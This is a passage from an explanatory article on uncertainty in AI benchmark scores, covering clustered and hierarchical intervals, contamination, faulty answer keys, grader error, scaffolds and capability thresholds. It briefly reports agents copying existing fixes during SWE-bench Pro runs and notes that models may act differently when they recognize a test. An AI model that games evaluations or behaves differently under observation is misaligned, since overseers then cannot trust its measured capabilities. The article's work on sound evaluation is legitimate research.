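Suppose a 100-question test has 20 passages with five questions each. A model gets all five questions right on 14 passages and all five wrong on the other six, so it scores 70%. The clustered standard error uses each passage's total deviation from that score, which is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for each of the 14 passages and 5 × (−0.7) = −3.5 for each of the other six. The squares of these totals add up to 105, so the standard error is (√105)/100, or about 10.2 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats all 100 questions as independent, gives 4.6 points. The clustered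 figure is what the usual formula would give for 20 independent questions, because the model got each passage either entirely right or entirely wrong.

In 2024, Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
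| MGSM (math in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the 95% margin grows from 0.9 to 2.6 points on each side, so its almost 10,000 questions are about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. The margin on RACE-H barely changes, although that test also has several questions per passage, so the number of clusters alone doesn't show how large the correction will be. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading tests were probably too narrow.

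Results from agent tests are often grouped at more than one level. For agents that operate a computer, results can be related because they share an app, a scenario within the app, or a configuration of the environment. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends a bootstrap that, within each app, resamples scenarios, then configurations, then runs. Resampling only the runs gives intervals that are much too narrow for generalized accuracy.

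Benchmarks don't always label which questions are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used a language model's numerical representations of prompts to group those with similar meanings. Four sets of attack prompts averaged between 1.3 and 5.6 prompts per cluster. All the benchmarks they checked showed some clustering, including GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

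### When a benchmark has few sources

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, but some benchmarks draw hundreds of questions from only a handful of sources. To measure the effect of having few clusters, Qiu had a small mathematics model answer variants of GSM8K problems from GSM-Symbolic, and drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems for each of four designs. The designs had the same number of problems and the same mix of difficulty levels, and differed only in the number of templates.

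| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval was between 13 and 14 points wide in all four designs because the formula doesn't account for related problems. About three quarters of the variance in success probabilities was between templates, so ten variants of one template provided little more information than a single variant.

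The formula for repeated runs also applies here, with variants in place of runs. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.74, the usual standard error should grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. This raises it from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap equivalent of a clustered standard error, raised coverage to 97% with 50 templates but only to 85% with ten. Qiu applied the same method to sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one, because data from a single project contain no differences between projects to resample.

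Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from other data. For the math problems, he used 15 GSM8K questions that he kept out of the tests. For SWE-bench, he used the public results of ten earlier agents on the same tasks. Widening the usual intervals to account for this correlation gave coverage of 93% to 98%, even for tests from a single project. When the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was sometimes only 76%.

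Tasks from the same software project are much less alike than tasks from the same template, with a median correlation of only 0.034 in SWE-bench. Even a correlation this small widens the interval noticeably when each project has many tasks. The 500 tasks come from 12 projects, or about 42 per project, and if the projects were equally large, the formula would give √(1 + 41 × 0.034), or about 1.5. An interval meant to cover Python projects in general should therefore be at least 1.5 times as wide as the usual one. It should probably be wider still, because the projects differ greatly in size and 12 are few to judge from. Qiu's own intervals have a narrower target, the score on all 500 tasks.

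### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They compared three ways of calculating an estimate and a 95% interval, using both real and simulated results.

The simple average treats each question as one result and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The method NIST calls regression-free also uses averages but accounts for several runs per question, with a separate formula for each kind of accuracy. The remaining method fits a statistical model, called a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), to all the answers.

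According to NIST, different methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but intervals of different widths. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than the regression-free method did. For generalized accuracy, the simple average again gave the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the GLMM.

In its basic form, a GLMM gives each AI model a level of ability and each question a level of difficulty, and assumes that

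log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty,

where p is this model's success probability on this question. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50% and can take any value, positive or negative. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2 and a 98% chance on one of difficulty −2. The model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers and difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. The generalized accuracy of an AI model is its average success probability over that whole curve of difficulties, including difficulties that no question on the benchmark happens to have.

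The GLMM's interval is narrower because the model assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve. It only has to estimate the curve's center and width, and all 22 models' answers help to show how hard each question is. With a plain average, the spread of difficulty has to be estimated from the scores alone. If difficulties don't follow the curve, for instance because the answer key is wrong for some questions and no model ever gets them right, the GLMM's interval can be too narrow or in the wrong place. NIST makes the same reservation by reporting the gain for GLMMs that are "well specified", and adds that a GLMM offers some ways to check its assumptions.

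The fitted model also shows how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about tables of penguins and logic puzzles called Formal Fallacies. On the penguin questions, the models' answers varied more from question to question (larger B) but less from run to run (smaller W). Extra runs would therefore narrow the interval for generalized accuracy more on the logic puzzles.

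Surprisingly, the difficulty levels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. An evaluator who wants a balanced test for AI models probably shouldn't rely on such labels.

### HiBayES and partial pooling

A GLMM is a *hierarchical model*, meaning it treats some unknown quantities, such as question difficulties, as draws from a common distribution that it also estimates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built software for Bayesian versions of such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works.

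Suppose a benchmark covers several subject areas, some with few questions. An evaluator could estimate each area separately, which gives very uncertain results for the small ones, or combine all the areas and lose the differences between them. A hierarchical model takes a middle course called *partial pooling*. It estimates how much the areas differ and pulls each area's estimate towards the common average, moving the estimates for areas with few questions the most.

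In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The 95% credible intervals were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall estimate at around 65%, midway between the two areas. Both numbers are correct, but they weight the two areas differently, so the choice between them depends on how much the reader cares about coding.

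The bars in Luettgau and colleagues' charts are much narrower than the credible intervals, but they show one standard error on each side, not a 95% interval. The comparison is therefore not a fair basis for their warning that ordinary standard errors are misleading. The usual 95% intervals for the two areas would be about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, practically the same as those from HiBayES. With thousands of questions and one run of each, partial pooling changes the intervals very little.

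On GAIA, an agent test where each of several models had only about ten runs per task and setting, most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%, as on the LeetCode problems. Luettgau and colleagues compared a statistical model that gives every task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, with one that uses a single binomial rate for similar tasks. The model with separate rates was clearly better on a standard measure of how well a model would predict new data. An evaluator who uses the single-rate model here is in effect treating runs as independent when they aren't.

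### What the narrower interval depends on

Hierarchical models need more assumptions than a clustered standard error, and those assumptions can strongly influence the result when data are scarce. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends these models for tasks with few questions, but warns that prior knowledge can be hard to express as a prior distribution and that the models take more computation than a bootstrap.

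In the coding and reasoning example, the prior is stronger than it looks. It gives the difference between subject areas a typical size of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The actual scores, 47% and 84%, are 1.8 apart on that scale, but 8,000 answers were enough to override the prior. With the same scores and only 20 questions per area, the two estimates would have been within a few points of each other, with fairly narrow intervals around the wrong values. The paper calls its priors "mildly informative", which is true only for large tests.

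Llewellyn and colleagues give an example with real data. Their hierarchical model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, and it averages the rates of the clusters it finds without allowing for the clusters that another benchmark might have contained. On one set of attack prompts, the usual interval for a small model's rate of harmful responses was 22% to 40%. The hierarchical interval was 24% to 28%, even though the method estimated *fewer* independent prompts than the usual formula assumes. A different measure of prompt similarity gave 25% to 26%. Clusters labeled by people gave 20% to 20% after rounding, which overlaps neither of the other hierarchical intervals. The researchers suggest that fixed labels may suit this set of prompts badly. Even so, the choice of clusters moved the estimate by more than the width of any of the three hierarchical intervals, and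 none of them includes that uncertainty.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper that uses the HiBayES software, makes the best case for the hierarchical approach. It compared four methods on decreasing amounts of data from an agent benchmark. As the data shrank, the estimated effect of giving a model more reasoning effort changed four times as much with the cluster bootstrap as with the Bayesian model. This stability helps an evaluator who can do only a few runs. But a strong prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are right, so stability is weaker evidence than coverage measured against a known true value.

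For a published score, the clustered interval is a sensible default when there are at least a few dozen clusters, because it requires no assumption about how difficulty is distributed. A hierarchical interval is worth adding if the evaluator also publishes the priors and the result of changing them. With fewer clusters, it is usually best to use the correlation from earlier results, as Qiu did. Other people can check any of these intervals only if the evaluator releases the result of every run, labeled with its question and source.

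## Which errors does the interval leave out?

Every interval so far, including the clustered and hierarchical ones, accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen and how the model answered them. It leaves out *systematic errors*, which push the score in the same direction every time and do not shrink with more questions or runs.

Suppose a model's generalized accuracy is 70%, but the marking program rejects 5% of its correct answers, perhaps because it doesn't recognize "0.5" as "1/2". The expected score is then 0.95 × 70% = 66.5%. As the test gets longer, the ordinary interval narrows around 66.5% rather than 70%.

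| Questions | Typical 95% interval | Share of intervals that contain 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% to 76% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 63.6% to 69.4% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 65.6% to 67.4% | almost none |

On the 100-question test, a 3.5-point error is small next to a margin of 9 points, so most intervals still contain the true accuracy. On the 10,000-question test, the interval is so narrow that the same error shifts it away from the true accuracy, and another 10,000 questions would not correct this.

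### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four public base models, which continue text and have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input.

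The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems together with their reference solutions. It scored 100% on HumanEval, with a Wilson interval of 97.7% to 100%. When the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong, the score dropped to 3.7%. Over 20 benchmarks, the same adjustment cut the model's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

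The adjusted score is closer to a lower bound on what the model would get on a clean test than to an estimate of it, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. Even the lower bound assumes that the researchers found every leak, and they may have missed some because a model can memorize a question without ever reciting it.

A common way to check for contamination is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested how much this check can miss by deliberately contaminating four models with 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points compared with questions that weren't leaked. But accuracy on paraphrases the models had never seen rose by 19 points, so the check would reveal only about 6 of the 25. The paper estimates that this kind of check misses about three quarters of the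 effect, though the interval for that share is wide (50% to 113%).

Agents can also find the answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied runs on SWE-bench Pro, a newer relative of SWE-bench with longer tasks. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Restricting internet access may also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, so copying may not explain all of either drop.

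### Faulty questions and answer keys

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified were supposed to be free of such faults, since three experts had reviewed each one before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

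The 59.4% of audited tasks that OpenAI found faulty comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, and OpenAI picked the 138 it did cover because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% can't apply to the full set. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the error rate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

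Contamination instead raises the same score. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a task's ID and a few pieces of its description. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and on more than 18% the model could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests.

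The faulty tests make scores too low and the leaks make them too high, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. They also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Investigator agents supervised by researchers counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. Some tests reject valid solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged inadequate checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

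### Errors by automated graders

The rejected "0.5" is a simple grader error. When a second language model does the marking, it can make mistakes in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the effect. If the grader accepts a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

expected score = accuracy × r + (1 − accuracy) × w.

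In their example, r is 90% and w is 30%, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% has an expected score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% has an expected score of 84%. The 40-point difference between the models shrinks to 24 points. The two kinds of mistake cancel only at a true accuracy of 75%.

An evaluator who knows r and w can solve the formula for the accuracy:

accuracy = (score − w) / (r − w).

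With the earlier marking program, r is 95% and w is zero, so the correction turns a score of 66.5% back into 70%. People usually have to estimate r and w by marking some of the answers themselves, and the interval has to include the uncertainty of those estimates. If they check 200 correct answers and find that the program rejected 10, the corrected interval on the 10,000-question test is about 67.6% to 72.4%. This is more than twice as wide as the uncorrected interval, but it is centred on the correct value of 70%. Even with unlimited test questions, the margin would only fall from 2.4 to 2.2 points, because the estimate of r would still rest on 200 checked answers.

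Grader errors can be much larger than this. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with automatic grading and 95% after people corrected the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that one cause was how the team set the range of accepted answers. They ran each task three times and calculated the range from the three results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. The usual confidence interval also has no width after 20 right answers out of 20.

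Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%. This is unsurprising given the formula, because a grader that rejects good answers lowers the score only slightly when there are few good answers to reject.

A correction can also go wrong if evaluators save money by estimating r and w once and reusing them for several models, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one grader's r − w was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. At zero, the grader couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The correction divides by r − w, so a small value magnifies every mistake in the estimates. In one comparison of the two models, shared error rates produced a confident conclusion in the wrong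 direction. Fiedler recommends reporting r − w separately for each model, with an interval, which means paying people to mark some of each model's answers.

### Hardware, software and tools

An agent's score depends partly on the computer it works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic used six setups with different resource limits. The strictest shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one.

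Raising the limit had two separate effects. Up to three times the recommendation, it cut the share of tasks that crashed from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use solutions that required large software packages or memory-hungry tests. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points. I'd hesitate to call either tight or generous limits wrong, since agents that use resources sparingly and agents that don't are both worth testing, but a score is ambiguous unless the setup is reported with it.

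If every run uses the same setup, the results don't show how scores vary between setups, so no calculation on them can include this error in the interval. Anthropic writes that ordinary intervals already span 1 to 2 points and that these effects "stack on top of that, not within it". It advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

Evaluators also choose the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with the benchmark team's standard scaffold, then 78% with one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An evaluator who stopped at 42% would have badly underestimated what the model could do, an error called *under-elicitation*.

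A developer's own scaffold isn't always better, though. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the team's standard scaffold than with Claude Code. When METR (2026) measured the length of tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, seemed to beat METR's default scaffolds. Yet switching to Claude Code had raised Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score by 36 points. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for weak scaffolds and has to try several.

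A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is taking a test.

### Publishing the best score

Publishing only the highest score from several scaffolds or versions of a model tends to overstate accuracy, as did the headline that reported only the best of 20 equally good models. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So if ten variants all have a true accuracy of 70% and each takes its own 100-question test, the highest score is expected to be about 77%, and its ordinary 95% interval contains 70% only about 75% of the time.

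The effect is smaller if all ten variants answer the same questions, because an easy draw of questions helps all of them equally. It disappears if they also give the same answers. Its direction depends on what the developer wants to show. On a test for a dangerous capability, the developer would be tempted to report the lowest of the ten scores.

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented that the Arena let a few companies test unreleased variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about 2 standard errors too high by luck alone. They surely weren't all equally good, and picking the best one is a sensible way to choose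 a model, but using the same votes to choose it and to measure it biases its score upward.

To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but anyone can easily repeat the identical-copies experiment.

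The cleanest solution is to test the chosen variant again on fresh questions and publish only that result. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can publish all ten scores or widen the winner's interval. A 99.5% interval extends 2.81 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval. If each of the ten variants gets a 99.5% interval with correct coverage, then at least 95% of the time all ten intervals will contain their true values, including the winner's. For a score near 70% on 100 questions, the margin grows from 9 to 13 points. Widening the interval this way only works if the developer says how many variants it tried.

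### The skill tested and the skill of interest

The interval leaves out the error from measuring the wrong thing, which makes a score misleading even when every answer is marked correctly. SWE-bench, for example, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests, but a software team wants fixes that the project's maintainers would accept.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from messy code to fixes that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage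 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

METR says that this standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% human rate. That rate comes from only 47 changes, so its Wilson interval is 54% to 80%. An agent whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%, but it would get 63% if the true human rate were 54%, and 43% if it were 80%. A gap as large as 24 points would probably remain after accounting for this uncertainty, but its error bar should be wider.

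METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. Still, scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified can be far from solving 60% of real issues, however many tasks the benchmark has.

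### Widening the interval for bias

The best response to a systematic error is to remove it, for example by repairing the answer key or writing new questions. When that's impractical, an evaluator can sometimes work out how large the error could be. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. In the worst case, a model would solve all 484 and none of the 16, scoring 100% instead of 96.8%, so the missing tasks can't change a score by more than 3.2 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, since other runs have solved 11 of the 16. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI left out 23 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, and the same calculation gives a limit of 4.6 points.

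Such limits widen the interval. Its lower end falls by the largest possible upward error, and its upper end rises by the largest possible downward error. If faulty marking could have raised a score of 70 out of 100 by at most 2 points or lowered it by at most 5, the interval of 61% to 79% becomes 59% to 84%.

A Bayesian evaluator can instead treat the bias as another unknown, with its own prior:

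score = accuracy + bias + chance.

If the prior for the bias is a bell curve centered on zero, the new uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and the prior's squared standard deviation. That standard deviation is the "typical size" below. The table shows the 95% margin around a score of 70%, with a flat prior on accuracy.

| Typical size of the bias | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
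|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |
| 2 points | ±9.8 points | ±4.8 points | ±4.0 points |
| 5 points | ±13.3 points | ±10.2 points | ±9.8 points |

If a bias of 5 points is plausible, increasing a benchmark from 1,000 to 10,000 questions is almost a waste of money. The score only gives information about the sum of accuracy and bias, so the prior for the bias goes into the posterior unchanged. That prior needn't be centered on zero. If the score is 70% and an evaluator suspects that weak tools lowered it by about 5 points, they would center the accuracy estimate on 75%.

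Other data can help estimate the bias. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes Bayesian models with a term for the effect of using a language model instead of a person as the grader. If people have also graded some of the answers, the models can estimate this term together with the accuracy.

Opoku and Banahene built an interval for the effect of contamination that makes its main assumption explicit. They first measure how much better a model does on a benchmark's public wording than on new wording. Rewording can itself make a question harder, so they measure the same gap on control questions that have never been public. They then assume that the gap caused by rewording alone on the benchmark is within some distance ρ of the gap on the controls. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model does 4 to 10 points better on the public wording, and the control gap is between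 −1 and 3 points. If ρ is zero, the advantage from having seen the wording is between 4 − 3 = 1 and 10 + 1 = 11 points. If ρ is 2, the advantage is between −1 and 13 points, a range that includes zero and so is no longer evidence of contamination.

They report the result for a range of values of ρ, which they fixed before seeing the results. In an audit of five open models on two benchmarks, they found no sign of such an advantage. The upper end of the interval was about five points or less in four of the ten cases and never above 21. Given their finding about paraphrases, these upper limits apply only to the advantage from remembering the exact wording. They also acknowledge that their control questions weren't a random sample, so the interval for the control gap is itself a heuristic.

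All these widened intervals rest on judgment. A benchmark's results don't show whether a typical bias of 2 points is more reasonable than 5, so a developer who wants a narrow interval can argue for 2. This is a serious weakness, and it's the reason to publish the ordinary interval as well, which anyone can recalculate from the raw results. But an interval with no allowance for bias also rests on a judgment, that the bias is exactly zero, and the measured cases make that hard to defend. Based on those cases, a 2-point allowance looks reasonable for moderate differences in hardware and far too small for an automatic grader that nobody has checked. Sometimes no reasonable allowance can make the score useful. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on HumanEval, the clean score could be almost anywhere between 3.7% and 100%, so readers should ignore the result.

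## Does a score below a threshold show that the model is below it?

A score below a threshold shows that the model is below it only if the gap is large compared with the uncertainty. The same gap can be enough to show this for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, compares a benchmark score with a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. One checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. To test for it, Anthropic used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that people had estimated would take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold was an average pass rate above 50% over 10 runs. Sonnet 4.5 passed an average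 of 20.4 tasks, or 45.3%, and Anthropic reported that the model remained below the threshold. The system card gives no interval for this score.

Little depended on the result, because Anthropic wrote in the same document that its models had "arguably" reached the checkpoint already, and it had put the matching security measures in place. The same statistics would apply to a result that decided a release.

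### These 45 tasks, or tasks like them

An average of 20.4 over 10 runs means 204 passes in 450 attempts. Anthropic didn't publish the results for each task, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the variance is between tasks and how much is between runs. But they can use the total to put limits on the standard error.

The standard error of benchmark accuracy is largest for a model like the erratic one, at √(0.453 × 0.547 / 450), or about 2.3 points. The usual 95% interval then ends at 49.9% and the Clopper–Pearson interval at 50.1%, so even in this worst case 50% is at the very edge of the interval. The real uncertainty is probably smaller. If Sonnet 4.5 was as consistent from run to run as the typical model on the LeetCode problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the interval is 43% to 48%. The model's accuracy on these 45 tasks is therefore very probably below the threshold.

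For generalized accuracy, the standard error of 2.3 points is the best case. The worst case is a model like the steady one, which has a standard error of √(0.453 × 0.547 / 45), or 7.4 points, and an interval from about 31% to 60%. If the model were as consistent as the LeetCode models, the interval would be 33% to 58%.

With a uniform prior, 204 passes in 450 independent attempts give a 2% posterior probability that the accuracy is above 50%. If those attempts provide only as much evidence as 45 independent tasks, the probability is 27%.

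Anthropic's threshold required a model to "reliably complete a majority of tasks" that would take one of its entry-level engineers two to eight hours. This is a general capability, and a model's success on 45 particular bugs that people fixed years ago matters only as evidence of it. The 27% is therefore closer to the relevant figure than the 2%, though it still assumes that the 45 tasks resemble a random sample of the work Anthropic had in mind. They all come from Python projects, and some may take less than two hours.

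The word "reliably" is another problem, because an average doesn't show how many tasks a model can do reliably. Suppose it means passing at least eight runs out of ten. Doing that on 23 of the 45 tasks, a majority, takes at least 184 passes. Sonnet 4.5 had 204, so it could have done a majority of the tasks reliably even though it scored 45.3%. If "reliably" means at least nine out of ten, a majority takes at least 207 passes, so Sonnet 4.5 did not reach a majority in these runs.

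Systematic errors could also close the gap. If the tests for five of the 45 tasks reject every honest solution, the model passed 20.4 of the other 40, or 51%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified makes five a plausible number. Memorized fixes would instead inflate the score. The choice of tasks also matters. Anthropic's earlier system cards used only 42 of the 45, and Sonnet 4.5's score on those 42 could be from 41% to 49%, depending on how it did on the three new ones.

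### Three rules for one score

Anthropic's rule for this test treats a model as over the threshold if its score is above 50%, regardless of the size of the uncertainty. An evaluator could instead treat the model as over the threshold only if the lower limit of the interval is above 50%, or whenever the upper limit is above 50%.

The next table gives the chance that each rule leads to safeguards, assuming a test with 45 independent tasks, a standard error of 7.4 points and 95% intervals.

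| True accuracy | Score alone | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | under 0.1% | 73% |
| 45% | 25% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 55% | 75% | 10% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 91% | 27% | over 99.9% |

If the score alone decides whether safeguards apply, nobody has to show that the model's true accuracy is above or below the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of scoring below it, however long the test is. A longer test only narrows the range of accuracies where chance plays a large part. A model with a true accuracy of 55% would escape safeguards one time in four on the 45-task test, and about one time in 60 on a test with 450 independent tasks.

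Testing several versions of a model also makes it more likely that at least one will score below the threshold. If a developer has three versions, each with an accuracy exactly at the threshold of 50%, and tests each on its own fresh tasks, the chance that at least one scores below the threshold is 7 in 8. Anthropic guards against this in its biology tests by reporting the highest score from several variants of a model. The highest score tends to overstate accuracy, as the winner's score does on leaderboards, but here the bias is deliberate because it makes the test more cautious.

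Under the lower-limit rule, the person who wants safeguards has to prove that the model is over the threshold. This is a reasonable standard for an accusation, but it causes a problem in safety testing. A smaller test gives a wider interval, which makes it harder to show that any model is over the threshold, so a developer could avoid safeguards by running a small test.

The upper-limit rule requires the developer to prove that the model is below the threshold. A small test then leads to safeguards by default, so the developer has a reason to run a better one. But many harmless models also get safeguards they don't need, including nearly three quarters of those with a true accuracy of 40%. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how the harm from a missed danger compares with the harm from unnecessary safeguards, which the next section covers.

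Sonnet 4.5's score and lower limit are both below the threshold. Its upper limit is also below it for the 45 tasks themselves under the usual formula, but for similar tasks the upper limit is 58% or 60%, well above the threshold.

Anthropic called its below-threshold tests "rule-out" evaluations. It wrote that a model's failure to reach the target lets it "confidently determine" that the capability is absent, but that reaching it doesn't show that the capability is present. The upper-limit rule follows the same logic, since it requires the developer to prove that a danger is absent. But the test on the 45 tasks used the score alone, which justifies that confidence only when the score is far below the threshold.

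### How many tasks it takes

If the model's true accuracy on tasks like these is 45%, the test must be much longer for the upper-limit rule to show that the accuracy is below 50%.

Only the upper side matters here, so the evaluator can use a one-sided 95% limit, which is the score plus 1.645 standard errors. If the accuracy is at the threshold, this limit falls below it only 5% of the time. The score itself also varies, and 80% of the time it is less than 0.84 standard errors above the true accuracy. For the test to succeed with 80% probability (its *power*), the 5-point gap must therefore be at least 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49, standard errors. That requires a standard error of 2.01 points, and

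n = 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.0201² ≈ 610 independent tasks.

The number depends mostly on the square of the gap:

| True accuracy | Independent tasks needed to show it is below 50% |
|---|---|
| 48% | about 3,900 |
| 45% | about 610 |
| 40% | about 150 |
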